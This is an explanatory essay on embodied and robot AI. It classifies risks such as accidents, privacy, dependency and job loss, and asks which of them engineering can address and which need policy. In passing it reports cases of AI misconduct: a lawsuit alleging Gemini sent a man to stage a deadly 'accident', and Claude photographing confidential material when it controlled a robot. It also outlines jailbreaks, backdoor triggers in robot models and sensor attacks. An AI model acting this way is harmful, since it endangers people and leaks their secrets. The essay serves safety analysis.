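# Sorting the risks of embodied AI into those engineering can address and those that need policy

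## Embodied AI, its main risks and the two kinds of response

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine with some autonomy, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Many companies and researchers call it "physical AI". Because these machines can push, cut and carry, a fault that would produce bad text in a chatbot can injure someone. They also bring cameras into homes and do paid work that people now do. Some of these problems seem suited to engineers, who could train a safer model or fit a better brake, while others seem to need legislators, regulators and courts. How people sort the risks affects where research money and legal effort go, and published classifications disagree about where several of them belong.

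The Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), a US nonprofit, launched with a white paper that attempts to sort the risks this way, *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026). Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who started the safety laboratory Convergent Robotics later that year, credit the paper to Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking. It dates from mid-2026, since its funding table describes the market at that point and Häon (2026) linked to the paper on August 22 in a call for papers for a robot safety workshop.

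### What counts as embodied AI

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define the term as AI systems that are "grounded in the physical world" and learn through perception and action. They place embodied AI where two older categories overlap. Classical robots, such as the jointed arms in car factories, have bodies but little autonomy or ability to reason. Agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence, has the autonomy and usually no body. They concede that the label is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. (The NeurIPS conference published a version of their paper as *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*.)

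Alt and colleagues draw a boundary that is easier to apply. A system counts as embodied AI if it has at least one actuator (a motor or other part that produces movement), acts with a degree of autonomy, and affects the world without a human intermediary. A fixed camera that recognises faces fails the first condition. A robot that an operator steers remotely the whole time fails the second, and a chatbot that talks a person into doing something fails the third. Drones, self-driving cars and autonomous production lines meet all three conditions.

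The two definitions differ in how they treat learning. A delivery robot whose software never changes after it leaves the factory clearly counts as embodied AI under Alt and colleagues' definition, but only arguably under Perlo and colleagues'. The wider definition seems better for sorting risks, since a collision does the same damage whether or not the machine was still learning.

### The scale of production and deployment

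China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official of its industry ministry expects more than 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. These production figures don't show how many of the machines work without close supervision or what software they run.

Older kinds of robot are far more numerous. *Mapping the Physical AI Safety Gap* (2026), an independent preprint, cites the International Federation of Robotics' count of 4.664 million industrial robots in operation, including 542,000 that factories added in 2024. A full year of Chinese humanoid output would equal about 2 percent of the industrial robots in operation. Many of these are classical robots in Perlo and colleagues' sense, however, so the 4.664 million figure overstates how much embodied AI is in use.

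Investors expect the balance to shift. PAISI counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build general-purpose robot models or humanoids, and at least two companies have promised to ship robots to homes in 2026. PAISI also says that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". That claim is hard to check because no public index tracks spending on robot safety separately, as *Mapping the Physical AI Safety Gap* points out.

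Demonstrations are a poor guide to readiness. A humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. But it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it in case something broke (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*).

### How a robot foundation model turns an instruction into movement

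For decades engineers built robots from separate modules for perception, planning and motor control, or trained a narrow program for a single job such as suturing a wound. A robot foundation model is a large general-purpose model that does much of this work by turning a plain-language instruction and sensor data into robot actions. The common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a term that dates from a 2023 model called RT-2. Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey later work in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The basic recipe has four steps.

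1. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web to connect pictures with words.
2. They give it a vocabulary for movement. They divide each dimension of motion (how far the gripper moves to the left or right, say) into small ranges, and assign each range to one of the model's least-used tokens, the units in which such a model reads and writes text.
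3. People operate a robot by remote control through many tasks while software records the camera images, the instruction and the movements. Developers then train the model further on these recordings, until it outputs the tokens that reproduce the movements. Many developers mix in ordinary web data at this stage as well.
4. They adapt the result to a particular robot or task, usually with more demonstrations and sometimes with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well the robot's own attempts turned out.

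When someone tells the finished robot to put a cup in the sink, three components work in sequence, which *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes. A vision encoder converts the camera pixels into lists of numbers and maps them into the same space as the words. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes the visual and the verbal tokens together. An action decoder converts its output into motor commands. Slightly simplified, the formula that Kadam and Parsa give for the whole process is

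$$\pi(A \mid I, \ell, q), \quad \text{where } A = (a_1, \dots, a_H)$$

In each cycle, the model receives the camera images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the robot's state *q*, such as its joint angles. Its policy π assigns a probability to each possible "chunk" *A* of the next *H* actions. The robot carries out actions from one chunk, takes new images and repeats the cycle.

Models output commands in chunks because they are slow. A large VLA may run only a few times a second, while the robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. A model that finishes two chunks a second can supply fifty commands a second if each chunk holds at least twenty-five. In the simplest version of this scheme, however, the robot acts on an old image during the half second each chunk lasts.

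Newer designs depart from the four-step recipe. Many frontier systems attach an "action expert", a component that generates smooth, continuous movements directly, without using movement tokens. Others split the job between a high-level model that writes out a subtask in words and a low-level model that carries it out. The training data has also grown, from about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, to about 10,000 hours of robot operation for π0.

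All of these designs produce a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A VLA has no line of code about knives or stairs that somebody could inspect and correct. To make a robot careful around them, engineers have to teach it through the training data or add safeguards around the model or in the hardware.

PAISI states that developers don't let ordinary language models control robots directly, because the models do it badly. This is becoming less true. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents a framework for testing embodied systems, cites recent work in which general multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) folded towels, threw fruit and reoriented dice without training for those tasks. PAISI argues for separate safety research partly because robot models differ too much in structure for a chatbot's guardrails,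 the safeguards meant to stop harmful outputs, to carry over. That argument weakens if the same model ends up serving as both chatbot and robot controller. PAISI's other reason, that guardrails are brittle and often fail in contexts unlike the ones developers trained them for, doesn't depend on structure.

### Five properties that raise the risk

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the capability a model acquires when connected to actuators and sensors. Embodiment also changes the consequences of known weaknesses. For example, a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can now lead to a physical injury. PAISI divides the difference a body makes into five properties.

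The first is physical capabilities. PAISI's example is a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He waited, no truck came, and he went home. An AI controlling a sufficiently dexterous robot would not have needed a person to carry out the plan. PAISI notes that the alleged behaviour grew out of a long conversation, and reports no known evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted.

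The second is local computation. A chatbot runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests and limit access. Robots can't rely on a connection that might drop, so builders have reason to put the model on the machine, as makers of self-driving cars already do. A model in the owner's hands is harder to protect from tampering. This is only a tendency. Kadam and Parsa describe Google's Gemini Robotics as split between a cloud-hosted model and a decoder on the robot, though they also report a new group of VLAs with under a billion parameters that run on consumer graphics cards.

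The third property, anthropomorphization, is people's tendency to treat a machine as a person, and so to trust it and depend on it. Some products are designed to encourage this. For example, when a brand owned by the Chinese company UBTECH launched its U1 humanoid in June 2026, Global Times ran a photograph of a stylist arranging the robot's hair.

The fourth risk is mobile sensing. Robots need cameras and microphones that run continuously, and they carry these from room to room. In PAISI's example, a home robot has memorised the floor plan and the household's schedule. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs act only on the current images, so such a lasting record would probably be stored in the software around the model.

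The last property is general intelligence, which PAISI itself calls speculative. The idea is that acting in the world may make learning more general and efficient. Alt and colleagues give the example of intuitive physics, the sense of how objects fall, slide and break, which a system might learn faster by handling things than by reading about them. They also say that strong physical skills emerging from training on text alone would count against the idea.

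### PAISI's eight risks and how it sorts them

From these properties PAISI derives eight risks, in this order:

1. Harmful goals that a malicious person instils, by jailbreaking or hacking the system or by retraining it to remove its guardrails.
2. Harmful goals that arise because the system is not aligned with human preferences and values.
3. Accidental physical harm, especially in strange or unusual situations.
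4. Emotional attachment and dependency, with children a particular worry.
5. Loss of privacy, through the sensitive information that the robot's sensors capture.
6. Inequality and the devaluation of human effort, as machines replace paid work.
7. Malicious development, where the developer builds the system for harmful ends in the first place.
8. Power centralization, where whoever controls a large number of capable robots becomes very hard to dislodge.

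The list draws partly on Perlo and colleagues, who group the risks as physical, informational, economic and social. The list's first and seventh risks both involve bad intent, but in the first an outsider subverts a system that its developer meant to be safe.

PAISI limits the third to robots that do well in evaluations and then cause harm that nobody expected. It notes that current models succeed at roughly 80 to 90 percent of tasks in controlled tests, but sets those everyday failures aside because, it argues, no company could sell a robot that failed so often. Alt and colleagues are less confident that buyers will insist on safety. They point to British factories in the 1830s, where many workers lost hands and fingers to machines. The people who buy industrial machines aren't always the ones who work next to them, so this objection seems stronger for workplaces than for homes.

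PAISI states that the first five risks "seem especially amenable to technical solutions". It adds that governance research is also critical for handling these five and others, such as inequality and devaluation of human effort, malicious development, and power centralization.

Governance applies to all eight risks, so they don't divide into five technical risks and three political ones. The claim about the first five is that engineering can also contribute a good deal, since "amenable" means open to real progress. The word "especially" leaves room for some technical work on the other three. PAISI makes a similar point about the whole field, predicting that useful research directions will be easy to find but a complete solution will be hard.

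PAISI doesn't argue for its placement of each risk, but it does offer evidence that technical work can make progress. Researchers have already adapted methods from other fields, namely tools for reading and steering a model's internal workings, control theory extended to learned controllers, and safety tests first developed for chatbots. As PAISI describes them, these methods apply mainly to the first three risks. They provide little evidence about whether engineering can do much for the fourth and fifth, emotional dependency and privacy. PAISI's founders also acknowledge that their expertise is technical, and they started it to draw more people into technical research. That is no reason to dismiss the classification, but the placement of the last two risks needs evidence from elsewhere.

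### Engineering responses and policy responses

An engineering response is a change to the model, the robot or its supporting systems that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a cap on the force of an arm and a monitor that flags when a robot is in a situation it wasn't trained for. Such measures can serve two aims. Action safety means keeping movements within physical limits such as force, speed and distance from people. Decision safety means choosing an action that is right in its context. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot may move slowly and gently, within every force limit, and still have made a terrible choice. They argue that existing safety standards deal almost entirely with action safety.

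A policy response is a law, standard, liability rule, public programme or other institutional measure that changes what people and organisations must do or can expect. Perlo and colleagues recommend several, including clearer liability rules and mandatory testing and certification (a formal finding that a product meets stated requirements). Some policy responses affect who can obtain a robot without changing how it works. For example, Global Times reports that Chinese exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad from December 29, 2026.

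Many measures combine engineering and policy responses. In late 2026 China's industry ministry said it would seek public comment on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Under the proposal, users could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and the robot would have to encrypt the biometric data it stores. The switch and the encryption are engineering responses, while the duty to include them is a policy response. Distinguishing them is useful because they can fail separately. A manufacturer may ignore the duty, or it may comply and lonely users may still never use the switch. The residual risk is the harm that remains likely once both responses are in place.

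A law can also require safeguards before engineers have good ways to provide them. The EU's AI Act treats most advanced embodied AI as high-risk and requires monitoring, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Alt and colleagues judge that engineers don't yet have good technical ways to meet those requirements in such machines.

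## Describing a risk precisely enough to sort it

PAISI's third risk, accidental physical harm, covers several problems that need different repairs. Perlo and colleagues have an almost identical category, and the causes they list under it include badly specified goals, a poor grasp of what objects and situations mean, misaligned behaviour and malfunctioning hardware. Replacing a worn joint can fix a hardware malfunction, but it won't correct a badly specified goal.

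The label also covers different risks in the two lists. Perlo and colleagues count misaligned behaviour as a source of accidents, while PAISI lists harm from misalignment as a separate risk. If one called accidental harm a technical problem and the other didn't, they might be referring to different risks.

Describing the event exactly isn't enough to sort a risk, because the same event can have causes that need different responses. Alt and colleagues imagine an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound, which it could do by accident, intentionally or on command. Better fault detection might prevent an accidental release, but it wouldn't prevent one that someone deliberately ordered.

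So a description has to separate these cases before anyone can sort them. Three published schemes help with this. They divide the risks by the resulting harm, by where the problem starts, and by the kind of safety that fails.

### Dividing the risks by harm

Perlo and colleagues sort twelve specific risks into their four groups. The examples below are theirs, in shortened form.

| Group | Specific risk | Example |
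|---|---|---|
| Physical | Purposeful or malicious harm | Someone jailbreaks a robot and makes it run into people |
| Physical | Accidental harm | A humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table |
| Informational | Privacy violations | A robot infers people's physical preferences without their consent |
| Informational | Misinformation | A robot passes on its developer's talking points while folding laundry |
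| Economic | Labour displacement | Robots take over work as tourist guides or teachers |
| Economic | Socioeconomic inequality | A wealthy person buys a fleet of humanoids while others have to rent |
| Economic | Power concentration | Employers rely less on workers and respond less to their needs |
| Social | Bias and discrimination | A peacekeeping robot treats people differently by skin colour |
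| Social | Accountability and liability | A robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ and it is unclear who should pay |
| Social | Trust and transparency | A self-driving car suddenly changes lanes and nobody can tell why |
| Social | Attachment to robots | A person falls in love with a robot and is distraught when its memory disappears |
| Social | Transformative effects on society | People lose skills that they hand over to machines |

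This division helps identify which laws and public bodies matter, since privacy, employment and product safety usually fall to different ones. Perlo and colleagues use it this way when they rate how well existing policies cover each risk. It also includes harms that involve no malfunction. They point out that robots may cause economic damage because they work too well, which a list of technical faults would miss.

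The main weakness is that identifying a harm reveals little about its cause. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, objects that Perlo and colleagues don't analyse specific attack mechanisms or defences. This is slightly harsh, because Perlo and colleagues mention jailbreaking, sensor spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and hardware malfunctions as routes to physical harm. But they don't trace those routes through the machine, and an engineer would need that to know where to put a safeguard.

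The groups also overlap. Perlo and colleagues' discussion of bias includes a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passerby, which is also a physical harm. Unclear liability is a somewhat different kind of risk from an injury or a lost job. It mostly affects whether victims are compensated and whether companies have a reason to be careful, so it could make any of the other eleven risks worse.

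### Dividing the risks by origin

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models, divides the subject into four layers, each wider than the one before. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.

- The foundation model layer covers the trained model itself, including its parameters and later updates. For example, an attacker may fine-tune a vision-language-action model so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave.
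- The embodied system layer covers the loop inside a single robot, from sensing through planning to movement. In one attack, an umbrella designed to confuse a drone's tracking makes the drone fly closer to the attacker than it should.
- The supporting ecosystem layer covers what the robot relies on from outside, such as cloud services, communication links and software suppliers. A tampered software package can steal security credentials, which let an attacker send forged control messages.
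- The governance impact layer covers problems whose main effects reach beyond the technical system, such as disputes over liability, or recording in a home without clear consent.

A problem can start in one layer and cause harm in another. To keep the categories from overlapping, Gong and colleagues assign each study to the layer where the risk or the remedy mainly enters, whatever its final consequence. A fine-tuned model with a hidden trigger and a tampered software package may both make a robot arm swing at someone. Under this rule, the model belongs to the foundation model layer and the package to the supporting ecosystem.

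They applied the rule to 96 papers, in a collection last updated in June 2026. They began with 290 candidates from academic databases, major security and robotics conferences, and the citations in papers they had already found. Removing duplicates and clearly irrelevant work left 214, screening titles and abstracts left 150, and reading full texts left 118, from which they drew the final 96.

Gong and colleagues then coded each paper in two passes. They first recorded its target system, method, evaluation and assumptions about the attacker. They then translated these into their own categories and checked that similar papers were treated alike. When a paper seemed to belong to more than one layer, at least two of them reviewed it independently and resolved the classification by discussion. This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't show how often outsiders applying the same rule would agree.

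Dividing risks by origin helps someone choosing a response because it directs attention to the source of a problem. A monitor that blocks dangerous arm movements may prevent an injury but leave the corrupted model that caused them in service. Gong and colleagues also record the stage at which a risk arises and how much access an attacker needs. Planting a hidden trigger usually takes full access to the model during development, so the developer is well placed to prevent it. Many jailbreaks, however, need only the ability to give instructions to a finished robot.

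However, the boundaries between layers are less firm than the rule makes them seem. Gong and colleagues classify misleading signs that a robot reads as instructions under the foundation model layer and the umbrella under the embodied system layer, although both are objects that someone places in front of a camera. Their layers separate attacks on the model and its immediate inputs from attacks on the robot's wider chain of sensing and action, but a single object could attack both.

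The governance layer is also an exception to the rule because it is defined by how far a problem's effects reach, not by where the problem starts. A liability dispute, for example, usually originates in one of the other three layers.

Ordinary accidents also fit poorly. Gong and colleagues treat safety as a consequence of security and privacy risks, so it has no category of its own. Their definition of security includes reliability when things fail, and they discuss models that learn the wrong goal. But they did not set out to organise problems like a worn gearbox or a worker losing a job to a robot that does it well.

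The 96 papers are meant to be representative rather than exhaustive, and few of them cover the supporting ecosystem or governance. Some of that imbalance may come from the screening, which excluded papers without enough technical detail. The number of papers in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how serious its risks are.

Li and colleagues divide the robot itself more finely, into layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and finally "agentic systems", which add features such as lasting memory and tool use. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign that someone has altered, the problem begins in perception, even though the car then plans and steers as designed. This detail helps engineers, but like Gong and colleagues' scheme, it suits attacks and malfunctions better than economic harm.

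### Dividing the risks by the kind of safety that fails

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of robot safety in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. Action safety means that the robot's movements stay within physical limits, decision safety means that its actions suit the situation, and human-centred safety means that people find it predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period. A robot can follow every physical and contextual rule and still fail on human-centred safety, for example if its users trust it more than they should.

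This scheme is the best of the three for choosing an engineering safeguard, because Kim and colleagues also explain what each type of safeguard can't do. A filter that caps force can't detect a bad plan, and a program that reviews plans can't guarantee that the motors will carry out an approved one safely. Systems that learn a user's preferences can't give firm guarantees, since intentions are ambiguous and preferences change. Training the model to behave well improves its usual conduct, but if the training fails in a new situation, nothing outside the model stops the action.

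One event can involve more than one kind of safety. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze while holding the pan beside the child. They propose that the system that judges the situation should send its risk assessment to the system that controls movement. The robot could then slow down, stay 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough if collision were the only danger, and put the pan somewhere farther away. The example illustrates a design and isn't an experiment, but it shows why an entry that mentioned only "decision safety" would leave out the changes to how the robot moves.

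The line between action and decision safety can blur. One of Kim and colleagues' examples of a decision requirement is not pouring coffee too fast, which is a speed limit that depends on the task. Sources also disagree somewhat about how far engineers have got with action safety. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, an essay that uses the same three kinds, calls preventing bumps and pokes a solved problem and says that almost nothing guards decisions. Kim and colleagues agree that engineers understand action safety relatively well, but warn that its methods need an accurate model of the robot's movement and a definition of the dangerous states in advance. Cluttered places often don't meet these conditions, so this more cautious view seems to suit homes better.

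The larger gap is that job loss, concentrated power and privacy have no obvious place among the three kinds. Emotional dependency fits only partly. Kim and colleagues count misplaced trust as a failure of human-centred safety, but a robot could be predictable, understandable and rightly trusted and still leave a lonely owner dependent on it. The scheme also does little to distinguish failures by who or what caused them, since a model error and a malicious intruder can produce the same inappropriate movement.

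### A working form for one entry

The form below takes the question of origin from Gong and colleagues, the kind of failure from Kim and colleagues, and the harm from Perlo and colleagues. It is a working aid, not an established standard.

1. **Cause.** What goes wrong, and where does it start? If the robot acts badly, does it break a physical limit, or does it stay within its limits and do something unsuitable?
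2. **Property of the robot involved.** What about the machine makes the harm possible or worse? PAISI's five properties, such as physical capabilities and mobile sensing, are a good first list.
3. **Event.** What actually happens to bring about the harm?
4. **Who is harmed.** Which people suffer, and is the harm physical, informational, economic or social?
5. **Who could prevent it.** Which people or organisations are in a position to act beforehand?

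The last field lists whoever is able to prevent the harm, even if someone else is to blame for it. A burglar who takes over a robot is to blame for what follows, but the manufacturer may be better placed to stop it. This field will often contain several names. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes a chain from the model's provider to the company that builds it into a product and then to the operator. Gong and colleagues add others, including cloud services, and argue that responsibility should not rest only with whoever deploys the robot.

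Some risks don't involve a single event. If a warehouse gradually replaces its staff with robots that do the job well, the event is a series of hiring decisions and the cause is that the machines work as intended. The form can record this as long as the cause doesn't have to be a fault.

The form has no field for whether a risk calls for engineering or policy. It's better to decide that after filling in the five fields, because someone who has already decided that a risk is technical will tend to describe it as a fault in the machine.

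### One injury, four entries

Suppose a household robot pushes a visitor, who falls and breaks her wrist. The event and the person harmed are the same in all four versions below, but the causes differ, and so do the people who could have prevented the injury.

| Version | Cause | Property involved | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The arm exceeds its force limit | A faulty sensor reads too low, so the arm pushes harder than its designers allowed | Physical capabilities | Manufacturer, repairer, body that checks force limits |
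| (b) The model misjudges the situation | The arm gives a gentle nudge within its limit, but the visitor is standing on a stool | Physical capabilities | Model developer, company that tests the finished robot |
| (c) An intruder controls the robot | A network service accepts commands without checking who sent them | Physical capabilities, network connection | Manufacturer, software supplier, regulator that sets security rules |
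| (d) The robot obeys its owner | The owner tells the robot to shove the visitor out of a doorway | Physical capabilities | Owner, model developer, legislators and courts |

The intrusion in (c) is realistic. Gong and colleagues cite research that found robots' control software exposed to the internet, often with no authentication, so a stranger could read the sensors or send commands. PAISI's five properties don't include a network connection, which is a reason to treat the list as open to additions.

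In (a), a separate cut-off could stop the motor whenever the force passes a set level. That would not help in (b), where the push stays below that level. The robot would instead need a model that detects when someone is in a precarious position, or a separate check on its plans. A better model would not help in (c) if the intruder's commands bypass it and go straight to the motors. The manufacturer would have to make the robot verify who is sending commands, and a law could require this.

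Verifying the sender doesn't help in (d), since the owner is the person the robot is supposed to obey. The developer could train the robot to refuse orders to push people, but sometimes the order would be right, for example if a shelf were about to fall on the visitor. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* gives the example of chest compressions, where breaking a rib may be good medical care, while the same force in another setting is a crime. The difference is partly intent and consent, which no sensor can detect. One open question in the essay is whether robots need an explicit way to receive a person's purpose and authorisation. But an owner could lie about the purpose, so the threat of prosecution or a lawsuit would still matter.

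Each published scheme would merge some of these entries or have no clear place for them. Perlo and colleagues' categories would class (a) and (b) as accidents and (c) and (d) as purposeful harm. In Kim and colleagues' terms, (a) is a failure of action safety, while the other three are failures of decision safety as long as the push stays within the force limit. Gong and colleagues' rule separates (a), (b) and (c), which start in the embodied system, the foundation model and the supporting ecosystem respectively. But it has no obvious place for (d), where nobody attacks the robot and every part works. Tracing (d) to the model because it failed to refuse would assume that it should have refused.

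After an injury, it may be hard to tell which entry applies. Gong and colleagues warn that robots often lack unified records of model updates and of what the software was doing at the time. Without those records, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a faulty sensor or an intruder caused the injury. A forward-looking sort should therefore keep both entries, even if the first few accidents all seem to have the same cause.

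Dividing a risk more finely is useful only up to a point. A sensor that drifts with age and one that left the factory badly calibrated have different causes, but the same cut-off would catch both, so they can share an entry unless the aim is to decide who should pay. An unprotected network service and a stolen password both let an intruder in, but they probably need separate entries because the manufacturer can close the service on its own, while protecting the password also depends on the owner.

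## Tests for whether engineering or policy can address a risk

PAISI gives no explicit criteria for deciding which risks engineering can address and which need policy. It argues that methods transfer from other fields, but this argument applies to embodied AI safety as a whole, so it doesn't show why privacy would be especially amenable to engineering while malicious development wouldn't.

The tests below draw on older writing about when technology can get around a social problem, PAISI's remarks about what companies have reason to fix, and a review of existing law by Perlo and colleagues. The older writing isn't about robots. Applying it to them is an inference, and so is treating all of these ideas as one set of tests.

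### The case for technological fixes

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966), then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked whether engineers could get around social problems. He argued that social problems are hard because solving one means persuading many people to behave differently, while solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. He wrote that organising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy.

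He therefore proposed looking for "technological fixes", inventions that remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or that at least make it easier to resolve. One of his examples, which he credits to the campaigner Ralph Nader, is the safer car. Building cars that protect people in a crash is quicker, and probably more reliable, than teaching everyone to drive carefully.

His comparison of two contraceptives is more useful for judging robot safeguards. The pill works only if a person stays motivated every day, while an intrauterine device takes one decision. A factory-installed force limiter in a robot's arm is like the intrauterine device, because it protects people even if the owner is careless. The one-touch switch for a robot's emotional mode, part of China's proposed ethics standard, is closer to the pill, because it works only if a lonely user keeps wanting to press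 it.

Weinberg was enthusiastic about technological fixes, but he listed serious weaknesses. Fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them, and to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had discouraged large wars while leaving a very fragile peace. He also accepted that putting a fix into effect takes deliberate social action, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He thought it would at best buy time and give policymakers more options.

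So an engineering fix that works doesn't make policy unnecessary. A force limiter prevents injuries only from the robots that have one, and somebody has to decide that all robots should. Weinberg's essay is less helpful for choosing which problems to treat with engineering. Nearly all of its examples are fixes he expected to succeed, and he gives no rule for recognising in advance which ones will fail.

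### Three rules from vaccines and reading lessons

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed such rules in *Nature* in 2008. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they began by contrasting vaccination with teaching children to read. Both matter greatly to society and attract a lot of research. Vaccines have brought great progress against disease, but no method of teaching reading has achieved lasting or widespread dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective even over a century.

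They concluded that a technology works as a fix when it largely embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and the solution. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works even in what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional" US health care system. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, takes their major point to be that vaccines work everywhere. A reading method's success depends much more on who uses it. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of slides on why some fields advance faster than others, describes "social technologies" as needing skill and dedication, with results that vary considerably from case to case.

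Another of their rules is that people must be able to judge the effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria. The polio vaccine is a clear example. Pielke reports in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the United States had almost 58,000 polio cases and more than 3,000 deaths in 1953, and no cases in 2000. When results are this visible, doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate without agreeing about much else. The rule doesn't require unanimity, since vaccines have had opponents from the beginning. Pielke adds that success can make the benefit harder to see, because people who have never met anyone with polio have little sense of what the vaccine prevents.

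Their remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, more than two centuries ago, and researchers have improved on it ever since without needing a complete scientific theory. *The uneven evolution of human know how* lists vaccines as an effective approach with a "shallow scientific base" and education as a technology with a "weak core". The vaccine example is mildly encouraging for robot safety. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network chooses a movement, but engineers may be able to make the network safer anyway, provided they have something that works well enough to refine.

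The rules distinguish between two of the four versions of the case in which a household robot pushes a visitor. In one version, a faulty sensor lets the arm exceed its force limit. A separate cut-off acts directly on the cause, an instrument can measure whether it worked, and engineers have long experience of limiting force. In another version, the push stays within the limit, but the visitor is standing on a stool. No single part can capture the link between cause and effect, because the danger depends on her posture, the stool and everything else in the room. Investigators could still count the falls, so success would be fairly easy to judge, but engineers lack a standard method for getting a robot to detect the danger.

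The stool case is still an engineering problem. According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson advise that when a problem doesn't meet the rules, funders should describe the research as a search for fundamental knowledge and new approaches, which may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. A poor result on these tests therefore means that an engineering response is likely to be slow and uncertain, not that policy would do better.

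Sarewitz and Nelson illustrate their rules with one striking success and one striking disappointment, which is little evidence for general rules. The rule about an existing core also favours fields that have already had their breakthrough. Someone who applied it strictly before the first vaccine would have advised against looking for one.

Sorting risks requires applying the three rules to the safeguard, but it is also easy to apply them to the robot by mistake. Pielke, writing as the first Covid vaccinations began, used the rules to judge machines as fixes for other problems. They explained public unease about self-driving cars and AI, since it wasn't clear what problem these technologies solved or whether they worked as expected. A safeguard can meet all three rules even if the robot that carries it has no obvious purpose.

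### Methods that transfer from other fields

PAISI claims that researchers can borrow parts of a standardised safety core for robot foundation models, and it gives three results as existence proofs. It doesn't claim that these models have such a core.

- **Interpretability.** Researchers took techniques for analysing and steering the activations of language models, meaning the numbers that pass through a network as it works, and applied them to vision-language-action models. PAISI's founders did some of this work themselves. They found that concepts from the original training on words and images survive the later training on movements.
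- **Control theory.** Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating the states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure, whatever it does next. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it is already in such a state. Engineers used to have to specify by hand what counts as a state. Researchers are now extending the method to latent spaces, the compressed descriptions of a scene that a network learns for itself.
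- **Evaluation.** Chatbot developers test models against a "constitution", a written set of principles. Researchers have adapted this into large sets of questions about safety in physical situations.

A reachability calculation can be used to stop a movement before it becomes dangerous, and steering can change what a model does. An evaluation only detects a problem that someone else must then fix.

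An experiment that PAISI itself describes also shows how a transfer can mislead. Sharrock and colleagues had the language model Claude steer a robot. On request, Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and handed over the picture, although the same model refuses to give away a user's secrets in text. If a model that is careful in writing can be careless when it controls a camera, good answers to written questions about physical safety are weak evidence of how a robot will behave.

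PAISI acknowledges other obstacles. Many interpretability techniques may not work on action experts that use diffusion, a method best known from image generators. Public robot datasets are small and narrow. Testing a robot costs more and takes more labour than testing a chatbot, so developers will find it harder to cover a wide range of situations. This last obstacle seems the most serious, because fields such as vaccination advanced through trial and error.

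The transfer argument is therefore good evidence for PAISI's modest claim that well-chosen problems now yield "publishable progress in a single research cycle". That is a reason for a young researcher to join the field, but a published result may still be a long way from preventing an injury. The test for sorting a risk is whether a method that has already transferred acts on the cause of that risk. Reachability does this when a robot is about to drop a pan, but it doesn't keep an owner from growing too attached to a robot.

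### Safeguards that somebody wants to remove

Weinberg's fixes work well when people are careless or unmotivated. A drunk driver, for example, has no objection to a car that protects its passengers. In a passage Pielke quotes, Sarewitz and Nelson observe that a successful fix lets people keep the differing values and interests that block other solutions. A fix can't do that when someone wants to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

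A further test is whether a safeguard keeps working when the owner or maker opposes it. PAISI doesn't state this test, but its account of malicious use implies it. An owner may be able to remove the guardrails from a model that runs on the robot by fine-tuning it. Some owners might do this by accident. PAISI cites Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a language model can weaken its safety even when the user doesn't intend it to.

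Safeguards built into a robot's hardware are harder to remove on a large scale than those built into its model. Each owner who wants a stronger arm than the motor allows has to buy and fit a new motor, but once one skilled person has modified the model, thousands of others can copy the file.

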